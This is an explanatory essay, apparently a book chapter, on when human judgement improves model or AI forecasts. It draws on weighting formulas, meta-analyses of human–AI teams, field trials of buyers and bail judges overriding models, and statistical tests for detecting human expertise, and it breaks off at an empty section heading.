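When a prediction is yes-or-no, a decision-maker has to choose between the person and the model, but they can adjust a sales forecast part of the way toward the person's estimate. If the stock-control system forecasts 100 units and the buyer forecasts 140, the firm could order any number in between.

Suppose that neither forecast is systematically too high or too low. Let s_m be the typical size of the model's errors and s_h the typical size of the person's (their standard deviations), and let r be the correlation between them. It is 0 if the two sets of errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in step. If the person's forecast gets weight w and the model's gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the mixture is

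w²·s_h² + (1 − w)²·s_m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_m·s_h.

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (s_m² − r·s_m·s_h) / (s_m² + s_h² − 2r·s_m·s_h).

Suppose the system forecasts 100 units and the buyer forecasts 140, with typical errors of 10 and 20 units. If their errors are independent, her forecast should get a weight of 0.2, so the firm should order 108. This lowers the typical error from 10 to 8.9, even though she is only half as accurate as the system. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, her forecast should get no weight and the firm should order 100. Above 0.5, her weight turns negative and the best forecast falls below 100, but the firm would need to know r very precisely before acting on that.

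A colleague's usefulness depends on how much her errors differ from the system's, as well as on how large they are. A colleague who is exactly as accurate as the system, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the system's, would bring the typical error down only to 9.7. A much less accurate colleague, with a typical error of 30 but errors independent of the system's, would bring it down to 9.5.

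Like the wild colleague's estimate, the buyer's helps only if the firm gives it a small weight. If the buyer's and the system's errors are independent, averaging the two estimates equally gives a typical error of 11.2, which is worse than using the system's alone. Giving the buyer's estimate any positive weight below 0.4 reduces the error.

A fixed weight like this averages over weeks when the buyer's judgement adds a lot and weeks when it adds little. Her judgement might deserve a weight of 0.2 in an ordinary week and almost all the weight in the week when she has the garage chain's contract on her desk. A firm that always gave it 0.2 would largely ignore the contract, which is the same mistake as predicting that the professor will go to the cinema despite his broken leg.

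### Evidence that both of them have

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a model that shows why the buyer's weight should fall to exactly zero when r is 0.5. In the model, each forecast is an average of many small, equally good pieces of evidence. Suppose the system has 40 pieces and the buyer has 10, which makes her errors twice as large as the system's. If her 10 pieces are all among the system's 40, the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, and her weight is zero because she has no private information. If none of her pieces are among the system's, r is zero and she deserves a weight of 0.2, which is her 10 pieces out of a total of 50.

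Even weak evidence can matter a great deal if it is new. In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of real cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one is consulted and flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both flag the patient using different evidence, the chance is 83 per cent.

That calculation goes badly wrong if the buyer and the AI relied on the same evidence, and people often fail to notice when this happens. The buyer may think the AI's forecast of rising sales confirms her impression, when both came from last month's figures. Economists call this correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues work out that if she treats the AI's advice as wholly independent of what she knows, it always improves her forecasts when she already has less than half of the AI's evidence. If she has more than half,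 advice from a weak AI makes them worse.

Suppose a forecaster already has two-thirds of the AI's evidence, and her own evidence is worth as much as the background knowledge everybody starts with. Under the paper's formulas, the AI's advice makes her forecasts worse if the AI has less than about two-thirds as much evidence as she does. If it has between about two-thirds and 1.1 times as much, she and the AI together forecast better than either alone. Above that range, the firm does better to use the AI's forecast alone.

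Amin and colleagues conclude that once an AI is good enough, it always does better alone than with a person, unless people learn to use its advice better. The conclusion depends on the bias they assume, because someone who weighed the evidence perfectly could never do worse with more of it. The doctors in the seven medical sets mostly made a different mistake, which was to give the AI's advice too little weight on evidence they had misread. So I trust the warning about shared evidence more than the exact thresholds.

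The person may also not know how good the AI is, particularly when it is new. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a forecaster can be sure of gaining from an AI if she knows only that its forecasts track the truth to some minimum degree. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated, or tend to go in opposite directions, moving her forecast a little towards the AI's new information is certain to improve it on average. If she and the AI tend to err in the same direction, she has that guarantee only when the AI is good enough, and her own forecasts poor enough, to make up for the overlap in their errors.

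People and language models tend to err in the same direction. Byun and Wilder compared them on ForecastBench, a collection of questions from prediction markets and published data series, and found a correlation of 0.96 between their errors. On the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. Instructing the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered these to 0.50 and −0.34. But the drop to −0.34 was the only case, among 12 combinations of instructions and tasks, in which a positive correlation became negative. The models were GPT-5 and a smaller version of it, so the figures may differ for newer ones. But as long as people and models read the same public sources, I expect much of the overlap to remain.

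Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) go further in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, arguing that once the partners' errors are correlated above a certain level, no rule for choosing between their answers can beat the better partner. When two partners nearly always fail on the same cases, the few remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both are close to guessing, so their stated confidence is not a good guide to which one is right. Guo and colleagues set the cut-off at roughly the partners' accuracy, but that formula holds only when both are right about half the time. They also apply it to partners who are right 80 per cent of the time, and I would ignore the cut-off they get there. Their result covers only rules that use the two answers and the confidence behind them, so the limit does not apply if the buyer tells the system about the phone call and it works out a new forecast.

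### What happened in the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the largest early test of these ideas. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Some of that shortfall may be luck, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance.

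The average combined two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. One research team had run the same experiment on several tasks, with the same kind of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. With the AI's help, people went from 55 to 69 per cent correct on fake hotel reviews, and from 81 to 90 per cent on pictures of birds.

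In Meehl's terms, people judging hotel reviews spoiled four more of every 100 AI answers than they corrected, while people judging birds corrected 17 more than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but simple counting probably explains part of it. Suppose someone catches 60 per cent of an AI's mistakes and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI is right 70 times in 100, she corrects 18 answers and spoils 7. If it is right 95 times in 100, she is just as perceptive but has only 5 mistakes to find, so she corrects 3 answers and spoils 9 or 10.

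Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the data. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The results were similar. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, since people checked only 30 at each stage.

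*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a tournament in which people and language models predicted how new ventures would do. Combining the best human's forecasts with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person with a model. These pairings combined only finished forecasts, so the people had no chance to give a model information it lacked.

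The hotel and bird experiments have a similar limit. People and AI looked at the same reviews and pictures, so these experiments tested whether people could weigh shared evidence better than the AI, which they often can't. They did not test what happens when a person has information the AI lacks, such as something learned in a phone call.

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis also had the AI make a complete recommendation, which the person then accepted or rejected. Only three assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those three showed a gain of 0.22 over the better of the person or the AI working alone, but with so few experiments, the gain could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work again did better than those that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such experiments may differ from the rest in other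 ways, and that only controlled trials can show whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

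## Do professionals improve on the model when they overrule it?

Professionals can often gather extra information, for example by calling a supplier, which people judging hotel reviews in an experiment could not do. Several research teams have measured what happens when professionals overrule a model because they think they know better.

### Parts for new cars

The trial in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* comes closest to the brake buyer's case. An American car-parts retailer used a model to recommend which slow-selling products each store should drop, based on local car registrations, the weather and past sales. Its buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer wanted to know whether the buyers were acting on pride or knowledge.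 Two business professors, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, designed a year-long experiment covering more than 30,000 products. Some stores followed the buyers' overrides, and a random selection of others ignored them.

Stores that followed the overrides made 5.77 per cent less profit. For products new to the market, however, overrides raised profit by more than 23 per cent. Most car parts are for older models, so the gains on new products were too small to offset the losses on the rest.

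A new part has almost no sales history, so the model has little data to work with. That history also builds up slowly in this trade, because owners take cars under warranty to dealerships, which get their parts from the original manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns which parts are in demand before an independent shop does. Kesavan and Kushwaha found in interviews that buyers and suppliers exchange this information all the time.

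That explanation is plausible, but a more mundane one also fits. Overriding this model meant keeping a product it recommended dropping, so a simple rule of never dropping a new part might have earned much of the same 23 per cent without any phone calls.

A later experiment makes the dull explanation less likely. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports an experiment in which buyers at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecasts that a stock-control model used to calculate stock levels. Profit was 4.92 per cent higher than with no human intervention. The buyers were now changing numbers, so they had to get both the direction and the size of each change roughly right.

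Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix shows how much they had to get right. Let e be the model's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let a be the buyer's adjustment. The adjusted forecast has an error of e + a, and the variance of that error is

var(e) + var(a) + 2 × cov(e, a).

The middle term, var(a), is the variance that adjustments add when they vary at random. The last term, 2cov(e, a), is negative when buyers tend to cut forecasts that are too high and raise ones that are too low. Adjusting reduces the variance only if cov(e, a) is below −½ var(a), so a buyer with real private information can still make forecasts worse by adjusting them too much. These buyers met that condition, since their adjustments added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130. The average adjustment was only 0.32, so the improvement did not come from shifting every forecast the same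 way.

New products again gained by far the most. Adjustments cut the mean squared error of their forecasts by about 60 per cent, but hardly changed accuracy on established products. Adjustments also raised profit more on products from large suppliers, as one would expect if the buyers' news came from companies that see a lot of the market. But only 521 of the 17,476 products were new. The buyers adjusted the forecasts for about four in five established products, whether those products earned much or little, yet about 97 per cent of the extra profit came from the fifth of products that had earned the most the year before. On some of the poorer earners, adjustments slightly reduced profit.

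Overrides probably lost money in the first trial and made money in the second partly because the buyer's role differed. In the first trial, the buyer's decision replaced the model's, while in the second the buyer supplied one input and the model still did the combining, the arrangement Dawes's work on formulas would suggest. But the trials also concerned different decisions, so they can't show how much of the difference in results came from the buyer's role.

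### Planners who tinker

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. In each company, software produced a sales forecast for every product, which planners could then adjust to allow for information the software lacked, such as next month's promotion.

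The three manufacturers' planners changed between 61 and 92 per cent of their forecasts, according to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study. The retailer's planners changed about 9 per cent. At the manufacturers, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) thought this a mediocre improvement for the work involved. The drug company alone held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

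Large adjustments did much better than small ones. The table shows how often planners moved the forecast in the right direction. An adjustment counts as large if it was above the median size for adjustments in the same direction at that company.

| Adjustment | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upwards | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upwards | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downwards | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downwards | 79% | 82% |

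Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that planners make large adjustments only when they have good evidence, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Many small adjustments seemed to have no such basis. Planners could think of a reason for every movement in a sales graph, including the random ones, and some probably wanted to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tended to change more of the forecasts they discussed early, before they got tired.

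Planners were also too optimistic. Fildes and colleagues used the records to estimate how much of each adjustment a firm should have kept. For downward adjustments at the manufacturers, it was 99 per cent, so planners had lowered their forecasts by about the right amount on average. For upward adjustments, it was 45 per cent. A planner who raised a forecast from 100 units to 140 should, on average, have raised it only to 118.

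A few very bad upward adjustments did much of the harm to accuracy. Raising a manufacturer's forecast cut the median error from 20.2 to 17.6 per cent, but it increased the mean error, which the worst cases dominate, from 29.1 to 39.6 per cent. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning upward adjustments and keeping the downward ones would have improved the manufacturers' accuracy by over 20 points instead of 3.6. They don't recommend a ban, because promotions do raise sales.

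Some of the planners' successes may have had nothing to do with private information, because the software was not very good. At the retailer, using the previous week's sales as the forecast was more accurate than using the software. A planner looking at the same sales graph could have spotted some of the software's errors.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) added to the doubt with a reanalysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically helped on only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments again did worse, and large downward ones did well. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the software lacked. More often, they seemed to be reacting to cues that predicted little or nothing.

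### What a detained person would have done

A shop that stops stocking a part never learns how many it would have sold. The car-parts trial got round this by keeping the part in some stores and dropping it in others. Courts face a harder problem, because a judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns how the defendant would have behaved if released, and courts will not release people at random to find out. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the outcomes needed to check a decision exist only for the people the decision-maker selected, such as the defendants a judge released.

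In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large American city where a points-based risk score recommends releasing about 84 per cent of defendants. The judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends.

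The behaviour of released defendants with low scores is not a reliable test of the model, because judges chose whom to release. The model will look better than it is if judges are good at spotting trouble, since the people they release will be safer than others with the same scores, and worse if judges are bad at it. Guessing how detained defendants would have behaved doesn't help much either. The share of judges who do worse than the model ranges from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether one assumes that none or all of those defendants would have misbehaved.

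The court's rota makes it possible to estimate the missing information. Judges take turns on shifts around the clock, so which judge a defendant gets at a given time is close to random. Every judge therefore sees much the same mix of people, but some release just over 70 per cent of them and others more than 95 per cent. If a judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be close to the rate for the whole mix. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to 100 per cent release. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent for all defendants. They did the same for defendants below each cut-off on the risk score. For the 84.5 per cent whom the model would release, the estimate was 13.8 per cent.

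They could then compare each judge with a model that released the same share of people. Suppose a judge releases 84.5 per cent of defendants and 16 per cent of those misbehave. If the model had released the same share, 13.8 per cent would have misbehaved, so the judge's choices added 2.2 percentage points to the misconduct rate. Leniency alone does not make a judge look unskilled on this measure, because the model is equally lenient.

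On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the model. Nearly 70 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. Among the people the judges released, 15.9 per cent misbehaved, compared with an expected 14.7 per cent if the court had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to slightly more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free.

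The other 10 per cent of judges beat the model, and luck does not seem to explain it. A judge's results in the first half of the period predicted that judge's results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

### What the better judges attended to

The better judges overrode the model about as often as their colleagues did, and they had similar experience, politics and legal training. The only clear difference was that former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Because the estimates for individual judges are noisy, that group is defined loosely, and it includes every judge except those who were at least 90 per cent likely to be worse than the model.

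The better and weaker judges used the facts in the risk score, such as previous arrests, in nearly the same way, but differed in how they used other facts. Most of these were already on paper, because the judges usually decided from a printed report before a hearing of less than five minutes. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release someone with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. The weaker judges were also more likely to release someone with an aggravating factor noted by court staff, such as a threat to a witness, even though these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

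The weaker judges were also inconsistent. Angelova and colleagues modeled how the judges in each group usually decided, much as Goldberg had done with his 29 clinicians. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own habits, while the better judges did better than theirs, so the better judges usually had a good reason when they departed from habit. The weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the risk score, but only about 1 point of that came from their regular habits, including how they used the extra facts in the report.

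Shocking cases also skewed these judges' decisions. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail, which another judge had usually granted, their release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones, and the misconduct rate among those released barely changed. The better judges did not react this way.

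Better prediction may explain only part of the better judges' success. They were less likely to demand cash bail and more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol treatment. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, these judges lowered the misconduct rate partly by changing defendants' behavior.

A better model would leave judges less to add. When Angelova and colleagues gave the same inputs to a more sophisticated model, misconduct fell by another 0.4 points, and 95 per cent of judges did worse than the model. A current AI system could also read the whole printed report, including the notes on homelessness or mental illness that the risk score leaves out. Courts have been slow to adopt even the simpler improvement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find in *Man and Machine* that most risk tools in use are still old-fashioned statistical scores.

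### Discounts, hires and prescriptions

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, a model sets a discount for each product in each country every week. Managers who specialise in, say, men's outdoor sportswear can then lower the price further. They may notice a trend before it shows up in the sales data. But they set the same discount for every country, which ignores local differences that the model takes into account.

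In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report two experiments on these overrides. In the first, on 32,000 products, they blocked only overrides that the company's software rated as likely to do badly, and profit rose. In the second, on about 650,000 products, they blocked overrides whatever their rating. Revenue fell, and profit did not change measurably. Highly rated overrides did raise profit, so a firm that blocked them too would lose that gain. Poorly rated overrides again seemed to reduce profit, but this time the difference could have been due to chance.

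Zalando's software rated each override by comparing the profit margin it predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at its own. The overrides it rated lowest did turn out worst. This is somewhat at odds with the demand planners' record, since their largest departures from the software were often their best. But the planners' software was weak, and a large adjustment usually meant that someone had new information, whereas Zalando's managers could cut a price without any.

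Huelden and colleagues also describe a study in which Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer used past prices set by a business-to-business firm's salespeople to build a model of their pricing. The model's recommendations raised profit in a field experiment. Like Goldberg's formulas, the model could be useful without containing any information that the salespeople lacked.

Evidence from hiring and medicine is mixed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), as summarized by Angelova and colleagues, found that hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, could not be justified by measurable differences in how patients would respond to treatment. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines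 on medication. Perhaps they know when a guideline doesn't fit, though doctors might also overrate their own judgement.

### Where overrides gain

Professionals who overrule a model sometimes do better on average and sometimes worse. Overrides made results worse on average in the bail courts and in the first car-parts trial. They improved results in the second trial and at the three manufacturers, and made no clear difference to profit at Zalando. The improvements typically come when the model has little relevant data and the person has a source of information about the particular case.

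Both conditions seem to matter. A supplier's hint can easily improve a forecast for a part with no sales history, but it is harder for the same hint to improve a forecast based on eight years of steady sales. In the second car-parts experiment, the buyers could use their contacts for every product, yet on average their forecasts for established products hardly improved. Their forecasts did become clearly more accurate for the half of products that earned the most, nearly all of them established, perhaps because the buyers had more reason to take care over those.

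Recent information helps only if it concerns the case at hand, and older information can help too. A judge can learn almost nothing about today's defendant from a violent arrest in yesterday's case, but may learn a good deal from the defendant's long-standing addiction. The brake buyer's phone call is useful because it concerns a particular part and a particular chain of garages, and the system has no record of it. It would be more useful still if the part were new. But her news is good news, and the planners' record suggests that people tend to make too much of that.

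### Were they aiming at something else?

Recht's objection that people may have goals the scoring leaves out also applies here. For example, a buyer may have overruled the model to keep a supplier happy, not because she expected to sell more.

The bail study is less open to this objection than the others, because the law there permits judges only one aim. Judges may still have had other aims, so Angelova and colleagues tested several. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the model. Judges who were more lenient with some groups, such as the young or people facing minor charges, could look bad overall but fine within each group. Yet in each group the researchers examined, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse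 than the model. Judges who were more accurate also tended to do better on racial fairness, so the weaker judges were not trading accuracy for fairness.

None of this applies to sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge may weigh deterrence or retribution as well as the risk of reoffending. A judge who gives a short sentence to a man likely to reoffend might have predicted his behaviour correctly and thought he deserved no more.

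The objection is stronger in business. Blocking every override at Zalando reduced revenue without a measurable change in profit, so the managers may have been increasing sales at little cost to profit. Zalando's model maximises profit subject to a revenue target, which suggests that the firm values sales for their own sake. A manager with a lot of unsold stock from last season might value sales even more.

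FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes overrides with a different aim at a car-parts retailer that supplied both its own stores and independent ones. When managers overrode the model, they chose to stock less only 7 per cent of the time for the company's own stores but 37 per cent of the time for independent stores, in line with what the owners wanted. The magazine counts the reductions for independent stores as worse decisions because the products would probably have sold, but an owner who was short of cash might still have preferred to hold less stock.

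The retailer in the demand-planning study shows how badly an accuracy score can mislead. Its planners' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32 to 65 per cent. This puzzled Fildes and Goodwin, but it turned out that the planners were often estimating how much stock would keep the shelves full in all but the busiest weeks, rather than forecasting sales. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 to be safe, and the researchers' score treated the extra 50 as an error.

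So the score was unfair to the planners. But they had never worked out what risk of running out of stock was worth accepting, and they called their figures "forecasts", which could easily have misled colleagues who used them. They also hadn't checked whether their adjustments left the shops with too much stock or too little.

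## How can an organisation tell whether its people know something the model lacks?

A retailer's buyers can be less accurate than its model on average and still know something that would improve the model. The retailer could miss this if it only compared their average accuracy with the model's, which is probably the check it would try first. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an abstract example, which might arise in retail as follows.

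Suppose next month's sales of a part will differ from the usual level by X + U. X is a trend that shows up in the stock-control system's data, and it is equally likely to be −50, −10, 10 or 50 units. U is the effect of news from suppliers, either −10 or 10, which is never in that data. The system forecasts X, so it is always off by 10. The brake buyer hears the news and allows for it correctly. She also gets the direction of the trend right, but she always assumes its size is 30 units, so she is always off by 20. The exhaust buyer judges trends the same way but hears no news. He is off by 10 half the time and by 30 the other half, so his average error is also 20.

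The two buyers have the same average error, which is twice the system's. Yet combining the brake buyer's news with the system's trend would give a perfect forecast, while the exhaust buyer knows nothing that would improve the system's forecast.

### Swapping predictions between twins

Alur and colleagues' test distinguishes the two buyers by comparing pairs of parts that are identical in the model's data. Any model limited to that data must give both parts the same forecast. If the buyer can tell which one will sell, she is using information outside that data.

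The analyst pairs up cases with identical data and tosses a coin for each pair. On heads, the analyst swaps the expert's two predictions and leaves the outcomes in place. The analyst repeats this whole process, typically 1,000 times, to produce a set of shuffled records. If the expert knows nothing beyond the data, it makes no difference which case in a pair got which prediction, so her real record should look like any of the shuffled ones. If she does know something more, most of the shuffled records will contain more errors than the real one.

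Here are five invented pairs of brake parts.

| Pair | What sales did | What the buyer predicted | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rose, fell | rise, fall | two more errors |
| 2 | fell, rose | fall, rise | two more errors |
| 3 | rose, rose | rise, fall | none |
| 4 | rose, fell | rise, rise | none |
| 5 | fell, rose | rise, fall | two fewer errors |

Only pairs 1, 2 and 5 can affect the result, because a swap matters only when both the predictions and the outcomes differ. One in eight shuffled records will have all three pairs the right way round and beat the buyer's real record, and three in eight will tie with it. The test settles each tie by a coin toss, so on average half the ties count against her. In total, an average of about 31 per cent of shuffled records (1/8 + 3/16) count against her.

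This share is the p-value, roughly the chance of doing so well by luck. (A strict calculation adds 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of shuffled records, so 1,000 shuffles can never give a value below about 0.001.) By the usual rule, a p-value below 5 per cent is evidence that the expert knows something the data lacks. The buyer's 31 per cent is not such evidence, but five pairs are too few to show much. Even if she had been right about pair 5 as well, the p-value would have been 6 per cent. That figure counts only half the ties, which is a little generous with so few useful pairs, and counting all of them would give 12.5 per cent.

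Exact twins are rare when the data includes many precise measurements, so the analyst may have to pair cases that are only similar. If one part sold 100 units last year and its twin sold 110, the buyer might rank them correctly from those figures alone. Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive, but the added pairs match less well, and small mismatches add up. If the odds between the original order and the swapped one were 50.1 to 49.9 instead of even for an expert with no extra knowledge, the risk of a false positive could rise by almost 10 percentage points over 100 such pairs. An analyst can also pair cases by the model's forecast instead of its inputs, which tests whether the expert adds anything to that particular model.

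### Bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding. Emergency doctors decided whether to admit or discharge each patient. The model was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points total based on nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or come back within 30 days after being sent home.

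The doctors admitted 86 per cent of the patients, although only about 42 per cent of all the patients had one of these outcomes. The doctors' decisions were right 55 per cent of the time, whereas admitting only patients who scored above 2 would have been right 66 per cent of the time. That rule would have caught 97 per cent of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99 per cent for the doctors. On these figures, a hospital might well use the score to decide whom to admit.

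But the doctors passed the swap test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, 44 pairs differed in both decision and outcome. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the right patient. They may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not among the nine facts.

So no model restricted to those nine facts could fully replace the doctors, though one that also used the patients' notes might. Admission itself could also have affected the result, because a patient already in a hospital bed is easier to treat urgently. Alur and colleagues point out that a separate specialist usually decided on treatment, and that they counted discharged patients who came back. Both points reduce the problem but probably don't remove it.

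### Patients whom eight algorithms could not tell apart

No two X-rays are identical, so the original test is hard to use on them. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace the pairs with larger groups. They start with a set of models that an organisation might realistically use, and look for groups of cases within which none of those models is much help. Formally, for every model f in the set,

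|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group,

where X is the data, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. The cases in a group may look quite different to a person, but none of the models' predictions has more than a weak linear relationship with what happens to them.

In each group, the organisation then fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement. If the judgement and the outcome have covariance c in a group, and outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, the line's mean squared error there is at least 4c² − 2α lower than that of any model in the set. For example, if c is 0.1 and α is 0.005, the error is at least 0.03 lower. If c is zero, the line is flat, so the expert's judgement doesn't affect the prediction. An organisation can therefore use its experts' judgement only in the groups where it helps.

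Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, comparing how well three radiologists and eight algorithms spotted a collapsed lung. Overall, neither group was measurably better. But all eight algorithms answered "collapsed" for 148 of the patients, or 29.6 per cent. The radiologists could partly tell which of these patients had a collapsed lung, and they beat every algorithm on a measure of correlation.

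That measure gives zero to anyone who says "collapsed" every time, so it makes the radiologists' advantage look large. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition. The algorithms said "collapsed" every time, so they were right about those 106. The radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. The first of them correctly cleared 18 of the 42 healthy patients but missed 17 of the ill ones. The radiologists noticed something that the algorithms did not, but letting them overrule the algorithms would hardly have increased the number of correct diagnoses.

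The radiologists had no private information either. They saw only the X-rays, so a better algorithm might find whatever they noticed. The "true" diagnosis was also a majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share the same habits.

### Knowledge that would not change the decision

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) argues that tests like these measure the wrong thing, because asking what a person knows is worthwhile only if the answer might change what the organisation does.

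Suppose the retailer loses four times as much by dropping a part that would have sold as by keeping one that won't. It should then keep any part with more than a 0.2 chance of selling. The system estimates that a particular part has a 0.6 chance. If the buyer's news can only move that estimate to 0.4 or 0.8, the retailer will keep the part either way, so asking her won't improve the decision, even if her sources are good.

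Now suppose there is a one in four chance that her news would lower the figure to 0.1. If keeping a bad part counts as a loss of 1, the average loss would then be 0.9 from keeping this part and 0.4 from dropping it. Dropping it would save 0.5, and her news would lead to this a quarter of the time, so asking her is worth 0.125. Shah and colleagues prove that the value of asking always equals the average extra loss from sticking to the model's choice.

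They tested the idea on 25 combinations of five radiologists and five conditions. When false alarms and missed illnesses were treated as equally serious, consulting a radiologist tended to be more valuable in cases where that radiologist added more information. The correlation was positive in all 25 combinations and averaged 0.48. When a false alarm was treated as five times as serious as a missed illness, consulting the radiologist had an estimated value above zero in only 7 of the 25 combinations. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the radiologist's view would have left the decision unchanged about 97 per cent of the time. A hospital short of radiologists should therefore send them the cases that the model places near the cut-off for treatment.

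### Two-thirds of the advice

The original swap test assumes that a prediction does not affect the outcome, which is a poor assumption for college advisors, because their job is to affect it. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to a trial with 1,037 students at Georgia State University. Of these, 520 got intensive advice from specially trained advisors, who also had software that flagged students at risk. After six years, the graduation rate of those 520 students was 7 per cent higher than that of the others.

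The advisors logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they had given. After removing incomplete records, the researchers had 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They paired students with similar backgrounds and swapped the records of who had received each kind of help. They checked whether the real records were more closely linked to students' grades or continued enrolment than the shuffled ones. They looked for links with bad outcomes as well as good ones, since an advisor may rightly give most help to students heading for trouble.

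Five kinds of help passed the test. Planning a degree and recommending a timetable were associated with better outcomes, while correcting a timetable, warning about slow progress and calling a student in for an appointment were associated with worse ones. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded interventions, which is the basis for the estimate that advisors plausibly used information no algorithm had to target two in three interventions.

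The two-thirds estimate counts every intervention of those five kinds, whether or not anyone confirmed the advisor's reasons. Passing the test is necessary for expert targeting but does not prove it. Students who ask for next term's timetable mostly intend to come back, so timetable advice would be associated with staying enrolled even if it had no effect. Degree planning might help all students equally, and then giving it to students at random could also pass the test. Schechtman and colleagues prove that the data, actions and outcomes alone can never establish whether expert targeting occurred, because a process with it and a process without it can produce the same records.

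Even the claim that advisors had "information no algorithm had" is too strong, because the researchers matched students on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as their high-school grades. An advisor could pass the test just by looking up last term's grades, which software can also do. The researchers did not have the risk scores that the advisors saw.

The advisors' written notes are better evidence. One advisor arranged classes close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. Another learned that a student had no permanent home. But of the 166 reasons the researchers found for calling a student in, 109 concerned low engagement, such as missed appointments, which a booking system could record.

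### The hotline that showed the wrong scores

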